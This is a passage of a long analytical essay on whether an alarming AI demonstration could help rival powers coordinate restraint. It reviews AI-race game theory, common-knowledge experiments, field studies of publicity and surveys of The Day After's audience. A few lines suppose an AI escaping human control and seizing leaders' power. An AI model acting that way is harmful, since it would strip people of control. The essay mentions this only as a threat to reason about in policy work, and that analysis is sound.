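The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't depend on D. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire survives, so the fear of disaster counts only against striking.

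Suppose, for illustration, that the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, D is 100 and V is 80. The leader's expected payoff is then 40 − 50 − 10 = −20, and the follower's is −50. A country that expects its rival to deploy will therefore hurry to deploy first, even though its own expected payoff from doing so is negative. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 20 to 120 in this example.

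If a warning shot convinces both countries that D is 200, leading is worth −70 and following −100, so leading is still 30 points better. The only change is that the suicide region now stretches from 20 to 220.

A warning shot can even speed up the race if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the other's only 40%. Every extra 100 points of D then adds 10 points to the advantage of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have presented their own companies as a safeguard against worse ones.

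### Whether the rival can still wait

Tan compares leading only with following, and deliberately leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. With the numbers above, that outcome is worth 0 to both countries, which is better than leading or following. Tan excludes it by arguing that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The model by Abraham and colleagues differs on this assumption because it lets both countries choose. In the table with the shared loss, Tan's assumption leaves only the column in which China races, where D also drops out.

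The result changes when we include the third possibility, that both countries wait. Let q be the chance that the rival will wait if we do, and suppose that a country that decides to deploy does so before its rival. With D at 100, deploying is worth −20 and waiting is worth −50(1 − q), so waiting is better if q is above 60%. With D at 200, waiting is better if q is above 30%. A warning shot that raises D from 100 to 200 therefore halves how confident each country must be that the other will wait, though it made no difference in Tan's comparison.

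When the winner takes everything, the suicide region is exactly the range of V in which the game with waiting is a stag hunt. Below that range, neither country wants to deploy first, and above it, each does better by deploying even if the rival would have waited. Tan finds that a larger D widens the range and concludes that fear makes things worse. Abraham and colleagues find that a larger shared loss makes mutual restraint stable. Both describe cases in which the two countries will stop only if they trust each other, and will otherwise rush.

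This correction weakens the saviour premium but does not eliminate it. With the 50% and 40% estimates, each country needs to be 67% sure that the other will wait when D is 100, and 42% sure when D is 200. More fear, meaning a larger D, still lowers the required confidence, but never below one in six.

The race is under way, as Tan says, but that alone doesn't make a rival's next move inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two racing firms that can see each other's progress and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. In this model, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) are equilibria. When the danger is high, racing is no longer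 an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

That is more hopeful than the table with the shared loss, where mutual racing can persist however large D is, because here firms can react to each other instead of making a single simultaneous choice. If one pauses, the other is soon alone in the lead. Any further advance then adds to a danger it could avoid by stopping, so it will stop too if it is afraid enough.

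But Fudenberg and Koh also leave out the winner-takes-all prize. In their model, a firm that falls behind earns less and may catch up later. Tan's model fits better if one deployment will eventually decide the race and the loser can't respond. Whether that will happen is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for modestly lowering estimates of the benefits of racing alone, partly because opponents might steal the winning model or otherwise thwart its development, and partly because a rapid breakthrough could leave no human in control of it.

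The calculations also assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. In the table, if a second racer added more than 2 points of damage, a country would do better to stop even if its rival carried on. In Tan's comparison, D would no longer cancel if going first added to the danger.

Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs. They could guarantee the loser a share of the AGI's value. With the numbers above and D at 100, that share would have to be about 45% to keep either country from deploying too early. Governments could also make the leader post a deposit, which it would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2D but admits that nobody could pay this if D were the cost of global ruin. No regulator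 has authority over both the US and China, so either scheme would need the kind of agreement that the warning shot was supposed to bring about.

### Learning how far ahead the rival is

These models describe how rival developers respond to news that AI is dangerous. A demonstration of a dangerous AI also shows rivals what its developer can build, which can make them less careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) was the first formal model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures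 the enmity between the teams. A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners on safety in determining who wins.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that can skimp on safety to build AI first, and compares the risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Suppose there are two teams, each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and capability can contribute up to twice as much to winning as skipping safety precautions. The risk is then zero if the teams know nobody's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks, while a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

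More information sometimes lowers the risk. When e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 50% if the teams know nothing, 78% if they know only their own capability, and 67% if they know everything. Armstrong and colleagues also find that less enmity always makes the race safer, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between countries in which luck can affect who wins. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead in score improves a country's chance of winning. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the country with the higher score becomes certain to win. Learning the rival's capability can make countries more careful or less careful, depending on the gap between them. If they find that they are far apart, the one behind has little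 to gain from taking risks, and the leader can be careful too. If they find that they are close, both take more risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, in general, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In their main simulation, private knowledge becomes safer when m is 6. At that level, a country with a lead of 0.1 on a capability scale of 0 to 1.44 wins about 65% of the time. They expect races to become more decisive towards the end, as the remaining steps become clearer. If so, an early display of capability would be safer than the same display just before the finish.

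Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Soviet behaviour in 1957. The launch of Sputnik publicly demonstrated that the Soviet Union was level with the United States or slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower responded by giving new priority to a delayed American satellite programme. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. But Nikita Khrushchev kept the true number of Soviet long-range missiles secret while boasting about factories "turning out missiles like sausages". Americans believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race.

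These examples illustrate the model, one for each combination of gap and secrecy, but they don't test it. Still, Sputnik suggests that a spectacular AI demonstration might not calm a rivalry. Sputnik drew an enormous audience, each superpower knew that the other was watching, and both concluded that the race was close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that greater average harm from disaster makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous. Countries in their model choose how carefully to race, so a frightened country can take more care without dropping out, which is why the result differs from Tan's. Fear on only one side helps less, because a country facing a rival that cares less about disaster will choose a lower level of safety than it would against an equally worried one.

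Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger secret lead before its rival responds. This is consistent with the earlier warnings about openness, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once and can't make deals, so information only helps them compete. Rivals that can respond to each other's restraint also need information to check whether it is real.

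### Whether the problem is easier than it looks

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as all this theory suggests. In *An easy coordination problem?*, a short post from April, Grace (2026) notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk and that they are trapped in a race. They are some of the richest and most capable people in the world, and she asks whether a pause would really not happen if they met and decided they wanted one. China's leader would have to agree too, but she wonders whether the obstacle is that none of them has his phone number or that they have nothing he wants. She writes that she doesn't "feel like they are bringing their A game to this."

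Her post consists largely of questions, and she doesn't explain how anyone would check that the others had paused. Still, it usefully challenges people to name the obstacle instead of pointing to game theory in general. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), published a few days earlier, makes the sharper point that people may be racing even though it isn't in their interest. She imagines cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether there is treasure or an army inside. Tan treats the acceleration of American and Chinese AI development as consistent with the suicide region. It is equally consistent with both governments having misjudged D, and a demonstration could correct that mistake.

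Events since April have partly supported her. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh report, Amodei publicly called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Each of them now knows what the others have said, and knows that the others know. But an executive who meant to race might say the same thing. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a way to penalize empty statements. AI companies, government agencies and others would file plans with a public authority stating what they would do if particular things went wrong, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to do it. This would affect q directly, whereas a frightening event mostly affects D. A similar scheme between governments would still need someone to hold the bonds.

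Political leaders might also have a selfish reason to act. They stay in power through most disasters, so they can wait until the public demands a response. But an AI that escaped human control could take their power, and perhaps their lives. They might therefore respond as they would to an invasion, without waiting for thousands of deaths. *The Coalition* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, lists rivals that joined forces against a common enemy. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

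Unlike those allies, rival AI developers are building the source of the threat themselves, in the hope of controlling it. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI may not look clear or external, though it expects the danger to become clearer with time.

Fear of losing power can also push a leader toward racing as well as restraint, because a leader can lose power to a rival country as well as to an AI. Suppose a country that restrains itself while the other races loses 3 points more than in the table, because the winner would dominate it. With D at 3, it would need to be 71% confident that its rival will show restraint, up from 50%. D would have to reach 6 to bring that threshold back down to 50%. What the demonstration shows therefore matters as much as how alarming it is. Showing an AI break free of its own developers raises D, while showing one defeat a foreign army in a simulation mainly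 raises the expected loss from being left behind.

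## Experiments on public messages and beliefs about others

The models so far assume that players estimate the chance that a rival will hold back and then act on that estimate, but real people may not. Experimenters have tested this by giving everyone the same fact and varying whether they know that others have it too.

### Bakers, butchers and a loudspeaker

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) had people play a version of the stag hunt online. Each player was a baker or a butcher. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher would do that only if the price of hot dogs was high enough.

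Every baker learned that working with the butcher would pay. Some heard this from a messenger and did not know whether the butcher had heard it too. Others also learned that the butcher knew, and some of these learned that the butcher knew that they knew. The rest heard a loudspeaker announce the price to the whole market.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15% of players tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a report on a talk by Pinker, gives roughly 10%, just under half and 90%. The two accounts may refer to different experiments, since Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* says the team ran four, with 1,033 people in all. In both accounts, far more players tried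 to cooperate when the price was announced by loudspeaker than when it came by messenger, although the bakers learned the same thing about the price.

Thomas added that changing the payoffs made little difference to the 15% figure. That is odd if people play a stag hunt as the theory says, because the confidence a player needs depends on the payoffs. The bakers seem to have taken the loudspeaker message as reason enough to cooperate, without calculating much. A defence ministry may well care more about what it stands to lose.

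*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research, which also covers embarrassment, charity and hints. In one experiment that Pinker described in his talk, people read about a man driving a colleague home after dinner. He either asked her outright to come up and have sex, or invited her to see the view from his balcony. After the blunt request, readers were as sure of what he thought she thought as they were of what she thought. After the hint, they became less sure with each added layer of beliefs about beliefs. Governments often hint to each other, and a vague communiqué about AI probably leaves the same sort of doubt.

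Nobody can hold endless layers of belief in mind. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, think people notice that an event happened in public and infer the layers from that, much as Lewis supposed. They showed 57 people cartoons in which two security guards, Edward and Sally, see someone spill coffee in a library. Participants then judged a sentence with eighteen layers of Edward knowing that Sally knew that he knew, which was far too long to follow. Yet when the guards had been in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that Edward had reason to believe it, compared with 17.5% when neither guard could see the other.

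Those 17.5% were wrong, because two people who can't see each other don't have common knowledge of what they see. The mistake is easy to make. De Freitas and Pinker attributed too many layers of knowledge to a character while designing the study, and Huang had to point out the error.

### Too sure, too soon

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, found that this mistake can be expensive. Their game closely resembles Rubinstein's email game. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. They would like to have coffee together in the canteen, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. A player loses as little as a cent or two of a $10 stake if both choose the same place, but can lose $9.21 if they choose different places.

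A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and has to go to her office, so the canteen is risky. A player who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and avoids the canteen for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only rule that can never fail is for both players to skip the canteen every day. Two players who did this with full confidence for ten rounds would each keep $9.80.

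None of the 802 participants did that well. The 680 recruited online by Bolander and colleagues kept $2.36 on average, and more than half of them lost everything. Players typically chose the canteen if they arrived before about 8:50, and those who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that their colleague would do the same. Students taking courses in artificial intelligence lost less per round but finished with about a quarter of their stake.

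Players in Rubinstein's model refuse to cooperate however many confirmations they get, but the participants in this experiment cooperated after a few layers of confirmation and thought it was safe. If officials behave like the participants, private assurances between Washington and Beijing could start restraint more easily than the theory allows. But one side might then hold back, completely confident that the other would too, and find out that it hadn't.

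Common knowledge doesn't always produce the most coordination in laboratory experiments. In *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), pairs played a "weak-link" game, in which each player picks a number and the lower pick limits what both can earn. The players received advice to pick the number that would pay best if both chose it. Under some conditions, pairs coordinated more often when the players merely knew that both of them had seen the advice than when it was common knowledge. Devetag and colleagues had expected common knowledge to work best.

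Experimenters can also accidentally make a public message private. *Best practices in replication* describes an attempt to repeat a coordination experiment. In the original, participants read the instructions and also heard them read aloud. In the repeat, they only read them on their own screens, so they couldn't be sure that everyone else had the same instructions.

### A radio drama in Oaxaca

Field experiments are messier, but their participants have to live with their neighbours afterwards. *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019) describes a 2013 experiment with UNESCO in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico. Arias and UNESCO produced a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The village loudspeaker stood on top of the town hall, and steep slopes kept some households from hearing it.

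Arias used this to separate the effect of the drama's content from the effect of its publicity. He chose a random set of households out of earshot of the loudspeaker to hear the drama at home on a CD, and the enumerators hinted that nobody else was getting one. He also invited a random set of households within earshot to listen together in a cafeteria while the loudspeaker played the drama to everyone else. Interviewers questioned 340 people a few days later.

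Hearing the CD privately had no detectable effect, even though the script included a statement that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong. Only 59 people in the sample had been offered the CD, so Arias could easily have missed a small effect.

People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than those offered the CD to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour was beating his wife, and 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. The largest difference was in how seriously they thought the community took the problem, which they rated 0.65 standard deviations higher, compared with a difference of 0.35 in how common they themselves thought violence was. These effects are more striking because only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, though many others apparently listened from home.

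Compared with people out of earshot, those who could hear the loudspeaker but had no invitation also thought their neighbours took violence more seriously. But they were barely more likely to sign the petition. A broadcast may change what people believe about each other without making them act.

The biggest weakness is that whether villagers could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills rather than on random assignment. Arias found the two parts of the village similar in the housing records, but they may have differed in ways the records don't cover. He also couldn't tell whether husbands became less violent or villagers had just learned what they were supposed to say.

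Listening together also made people more pessimistic. Those invited to the cafeteria scored 0.42 standard deviations lower than CD listeners on whether they expected the next generation of men to be less violent. Arias suggests that they may have learned from the story how common violence was, but not what they could do about it. In terms of the earlier models, the drama could have raised D, the harm people saw, while lowering q, their confidence that others would change. A film about AI could easily do the same if it convinces the audience that everyone is frightened and nobody is going to stop.

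### Telling women what other women had heard

A larger experiment in Kyrgyzstan comes closer to isolating beliefs about others. *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* reports on 5,201 women, some of whom learned how many people in their society supported women's political activism. On its own, this information didn't affect their political engagement, but it had a significantly larger effect when the women also thought others had received it. Further tests with imagined situations suggested that this is because a woman who knows that most people approve may still expect punishment from neighbours who don't know it.

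This condition is weaker than common knowledge and may be easier to meet. It also suggests a weakness in separate intelligence briefings. An American official who knows that most Chinese experts fear losing control of AI could still expect his own colleagues to call him naive if he thinks they don't know this.

Gottlieb (2012), in *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?*, thought voters in Mali put up with bad local government partly because they didn't know what it could afford. To test this, instructors taught a civics course in 370 villages in 64 randomly chosen municipalities, while 31 other municipalities got no course. Gottlieb then asked 5,560 people how they would vote in imaginary elections. In villages that had the course, a candidate with a poor record had to pay more to buy votes, and family ties and gifts counted for less. Villagers there were also more likely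 to challenge their leaders at a town hall meeting.

The course worked better where a majority of a municipality's villages received it. One would expect this if voters care about what other voters will do, since voting out a bad mayor takes more than one village. In a policy brief, Fearon and Gottlieb (2012) call this evidence only "suggestive". Another possible explanation is that villagers learned more when people in the next village could repeat the lessons to them.

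### When knowing about others backfires

The Malian politicians adapted too. In municipalities that had the course, they held fewer public meetings and were less inclined to campaign on transparency. An AI company or government embarrassed by one public failure might likewise keep the next one private.

*Why women participate less in civic activity* (Gottlieb, 2014) found that the same course increased civic activity among men and reduced it among women. Many Malians regarded politics as men's business, and the course drew attention to this norm, which made it harder for women to take part. Publicity can strengthen whatever norm an audience already shares. If officials in both capitals already assume that falling behind is unforgivable, a spectacular AI demonstration could strengthen that norm too.

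*Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium* (Adida, Gottlieb and Kramon) reports an experiment in Benin that gave voters information about their legislators' performance. Good reports won votes only if they came with a civics message and reached people throughout the district. Otherwise they reduced the legislator's vote. So releasing an alarming test result might do nothing, or even do harm, unless officials understand why it matters and expect their counterparts to understand it too.

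All of these people needed others to join them. But when one person's effort can replace another's, learning about others' efforts can make people do less. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, told canvassers for a major European party how many of their fellow canvassers planned to go out during a national election campaign. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought canvassed less. A government in a prisoner's dilemma might react similarly to news that its rivals were slowing down.

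### What people think others think

A public event isn't the only way to change beliefs about others. If people are wrong about what others think, somebody can tell them.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh for *Misperceived Social Norms*. Husbands in Saudi Arabia have traditionally had the final say over whether their wives work. Some 87% of the men said that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and about three-quarters underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. They then offered all the men either a gift card or the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men who had learned the figure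 had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. There was no clear difference yet in how many had found one.

These men didn't need a public announcement, perhaps because a husband can sign his wife up without waiting for anyone else to act. The women in Kyrgyzstan were considering an action that would leave them more exposed, and restraint in an AI race is more like their situation.

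Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change and found a similar gap in every country. Some 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that only 43% of their compatriots would. Both numbers are about what people say they would do, and saying it is easier than doing it. The survey also found that 89% wanted their own government to do more, which any government can learn from a poll. If governments know about this support and still don't act, hidden public support can't be the main obstacle to climate cooperation.

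Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey about AI risk or regulation in 2025 or 2026, whether of the public, officials or AI company staff, in China or the West.

So Harris's "invisible consensus" is still untested. The Saudi and climate results make it plausible, because they show that people in a large majority can fail to realise that most others agree with them. But people could also overestimate how many others agree. In the NBC poll he cited, 57% of Americans said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. If people guess that the figure is 80%, publishing the true one would discourage those he wants to embolden.

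For a treaty, the most useful survey data would cover what Chinese officials think American officials believe, and the reverse. These data are also the hardest to get, because officials might tailor their answers to whoever they expect to read them.

### From bakers to governments

*When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (Pinker, 2025) extends the theory from personal relationships to political power, financial markets, bubbles and crashes. De Freitas and colleagues think that confusion about who knows what could also lead a country to misjudge an enemy's resolve. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiments behind them used everyday scenarios, involving hot dog buns, spilt coffee and awkward colleagues, rather than politics or markets.

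Butchers and bakers have no reason to lie to each other, and both can trust the loudspeaker. Rival governments can't assume either of these things. Nearly everyone in Quialana was born and raised there, so a listener could guess fairly well how the neighbours would react to the story. Washington and Beijing each have much less basis for predicting how the other would react to a demonstration of AI failure.

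A villager can also decide for herself whether to support a petition, but even a thoroughly frightened president needs the support of generals, legislators and companies, and the other side has to judge whether he can get it. Professional analysts might be less likely than the canteen players to overestimate how much two governments know about each other's intentions. That could protect a country from misplaced confidence, but it could also bring back the doubts about what each side thinks the other believes, which ordinary people ignore.

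The finding that seems most likely to apply to governments is that telling everyone separately can achieve very little. This is another reason to bring both sides into one room, the remedy for Rubinstein's chain of doubt, though we can only guess whether it would work as well as the loudspeaker. None of these experiments put officials from two rival countries into a game in which each side could gain by deceiving the other, which would be a fairer test.

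## Audience surveys of televised nuclear-war dramas

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on Sunday 20 November 1983, after weeks of publicity. Because the date was known in advance, researchers had time to prepare questionnaires and could survey people before the broadcast, which they can't do with an accident. Most of them wanted to know whether the film would terrify people or turn them against nuclear weapons. None were testing theories of common knowledge, so their results bear on those theories only indirectly.

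### The film and the argument around it

The film follows a surgeon, a farming family and some airmen in and around Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. The superpowers go to war over Berlin, American missiles launch from silos among the farms, and Soviet missiles strike soon afterwards. The rest of the film mostly shows burns, radiation sickness and looting. Farmers are told to scrape the top four or five inches of soil off their fields, and ask where to put it. Viewers never learn who fired first. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of the film's reception, that the Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, and that the film-makers did without its help rather than agree.

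*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, while Overpeck gives about 100 million. Overpeck also reports a rating of 46 and a share of 62, meaning that the film was on in 46% of all homes with a television and 62% of homes watching television at the time. Ratings count homes, so the estimated number of viewers depends on how many people are assumed to have been watching in each one. Even the lower estimate is about a third of the American population.

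Campaigners did much of the advertising for ABC's film. The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its members got advance copies, organised viewing parties and sent kits to local groups. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. ABC produced about half a million study guides for schools, churches and community centres, according to On the Media's *The Day After, Today*, a radio programme about the film. On the other side, the preacher Jerry Falwell demanded airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence.

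The White House also prepared for the broadcast. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *The Day After* (2022), a digitised folder of official papers, contains a memo by Kevin Hopkins, an aide who saw a preview on 2 November. Hopkins expected the film to have a significant effect on public opinion. He advised conservatives not to quibble about the dialogue or plot, or attack ABC for showing it. Instead, he suggested they agree that nuclear war would be horrible, then argue about how to prevent it. He also drafted a short address for Reagan to give just before the film, pointing out that everything in it could still happen under a nuclear freeze.

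George Shultz, the secretary of state, spoke for the administration on *Viewpoint*, a live discussion shown straight after the film. The host, Ted Koppel, began by suggesting that viewers look out of the window to check that their neighbourhood was still there. Shultz said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, which was already the basis of American policy. The astronomer Carl Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, one holding nine thousand matches and the other seven thousand. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, called the film simple-minded.

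A member of the studio audience asked whether everything they had just watched could still happen under a nuclear freeze. Sagan answered that a freeze would be an excellent first step. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a master's thesis on that season's media coverage, quotes the exchange and mentions a schoolboy who found the discussion more upsetting than the film because the experts couldn't agree. His reaction was reasonable, since viewers had learned together that nuclear war would be dreadful and then that the people who knew most about it disagreed about what to do.

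### Opinions on policy

Crossen and colleagues ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. Because the surveys were only hours apart, little else could have changed people's minds between them, but respondents also had hardly any time to think about the film or discuss it. The film did not transform their views of defence, armaments or nuclear war. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

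Shultz may have contributed to this, since some respondents could have watched him before pollsters called. Or perhaps frightened people turned to the sitting president. Either way, it was a strange result for a film whose director, Nicholas Meyer, had told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar."

Overpeck also cites a *Time* article on a poll in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought war was unlikely. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, lists the same article among those that found no effect. Since the two scholars disagree about whether there was a shift, it was probably not very large.

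Fiske reviewed research for a symposium on the medical effects of nuclear war, and *The Day After* was her largest single source of data. She cites fourteen papers and articles to show that the film had no measurable effect on what people wanted their government to do about nuclear weapons. The researchers surveyed national samples, local samples and classrooms, from minutes to months after the broadcast. Most of the fourteen were conference papers or unpublished manuscripts and two were news reports, so none is strong evidence on its own. But if the film had a large effect, at least some of these varied studies would probably have found it.

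The surveys could easily have missed a small shift in opinion. When two polls each sample a thousand people, chance alone will often produce a gap of two or three percentage points, so a real shift of two points would probably go unnoticed. Among 100 million viewers, a shift of that size would be two million people. Even David Craig, who wrote a book arguing that *The Day After* helped end the Cold War, told the Boston broadcaster GBH in 2023 that the film caused a "nominal shift" in public opinion.

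Craig argues that *The Day After* didn't change people's views because the public already favoured disarmament. Fiske agrees that this was part of the reason, since 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase. She adds that the film didn't discuss policy, and that television rarely changes political attitudes because people get them from their upbringing, their social groups and the great events of their youth. In 1970, researchers studied viewers of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the real bombings, and found that it made them more anxious but didn't change their policy preferences. If that result is reliable, being fictional doesn't fully explain why *The Day After* failed to persuade people.

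Some evidence also suggests that lack of room for opinions to shift wasn't the whole problem. In February 1987 American television showed *Amerika*, a series in which Soviet occupation troops travel under a United Nations flag. William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, asked people before and after the series whether the UN was doing a good job. EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank, reported that 49% said yes beforehand, which left plenty of room for the UN's rating to fall, but 50% of those he questioned again said yes afterwards.

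Another figure in Overpeck's history may matter more for coordination. In 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, and about as many suspected that the Soviet Union wouldn't honour one. In the terms of the earlier models, they already thought the loss from a disaster (D) was enormous, but they lacked confidence that the other side would hold back (q). A film about Kansans dying in a nuclear war could hardly give them that confidence.

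### Fear, helplessness and intentions

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and questioned the same respondents again afterwards. After the broadcast, respondents thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and were less keen to survive it. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

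These findings are compatible with the polls, as Schofield and Pavelchak point out, because the pollsters had concentrated on attitudes to government policy. Someone who supported a freeze in early November and still supported it in December would show no change in a poll on the freeze, even if they had lain awake at night and resolved to join a local group in between.

Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman published another study of the film in 1985. According to Fiske, people thought more about nuclear war after watching it, particularly if they had less education, and so did those who had read about the film or discussed it. Feldman and Sigelman, and separately Stuart Oskamp's team, also found that people were more pessimistic after the film about such things as medical care, food supplies and the chances of rebuilding the country. Viewers therefore took in what they saw but didn't draw a new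 political conclusion from it.

Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy (their belief that their own actions make a difference) or on how likely they thought nuclear war was, but Schofield and Pavelchak found effects on both. Fiske's review came out three years before their article but cited two of their earlier papers, so she may have given more weight to other studies, or they may have found more when they reanalyzed the data.

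Polls that Powell assembled from the Roper Center archive don't settle the matter. On average, about 40% of respondents thought nuclear war was likely or inevitable in 1982 and about 39% did in 1983, with no sign of a rise after the film. But pollsters asked about "the next few years" in one survey and the next five to ten in another, and some asked whether war was inevitable, so small differences between these figures mean little.

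People may feel more helpless and yet more inclined to act because a single film could increase both despair and worry, perhaps in different people. In a 1986 study of American high-school seniors that Powell draws on, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman found that worrying often about nuclear war and despairing of humanity's chances were uncorrelated. Students who worried were more interested in politics than others, while those who despaired were less interested. The villagers in Oaxaca who listened to the radio drama together similarly became readier to sign a petition and gloomier about the next generation.

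Stating an intention to act also takes little effort. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls after the film, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and most were supportive. Overpeck reports that the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, whereas Fiske writes that there was no flood of calls or letters to the government or the networks. Antinuclear groups did hear from new people, but most wanted information rather than something to do. Hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. Crossen and colleagues checked with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new crusade.

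Fiske's comparison of antinuclear activists with other Americans suggests why. The activists held roughly the same opinions, if a little more strongly, but they thought about nuclear war more often and believed that citizens could prevent it. *The Day After* made more people think about nuclear war, but if Schofield and Pavelchak are right, it also left them less convinced that they could do anything. Fiske advised pairing a frightening message with an action that ordinary people can take and expect to work.

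### How long it lasted

Two of the studies in Fiske's review tracked the public's attention until it faded, which took several weeks. The emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks. Other researchers measured people's feelings much sooner. For example, the psychiatrist David Daniel and his co-workers gave 37 people anxiety questionnaires immediately before and after they watched. That design can record the first shock, but not whether it lasts for the years it takes to negotiate a treaty.

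Pollsters for *Time* asked the same question, in the same words, over several months in 1983. Powell reports that 51% of respondents in June said they worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war, compared with 59% in late September and 60% in early December, eighteen days after the film aired. Nearly all of the rise came before the broadcast. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing everyone on board, and this may have frightened people more than the film did, though other events that summer may also have contributed.

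Powell suggests that by the autumn Americans were already about as worried as they could be. That is possible, but 40% of them still weren't worrying a lot, so some could probably have worried more. Nuclear war did rise for a while in the public's ranking of national problems. In the December survey, 18% of respondents named a concern about it as the most important problem, twice the average for the year, while 52% named the economy.

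The freeze movement declined after 1983, and nothing in these surveys suggests that the film slowed the decline. The surveys can't rule out delayed effects, such as a teenager voting differently years later because of the film. *The New York Times* found one high-school senior who expected to vote partly because of it, and another student who said he and his friends thought it was a flop.

### People who didn't watch

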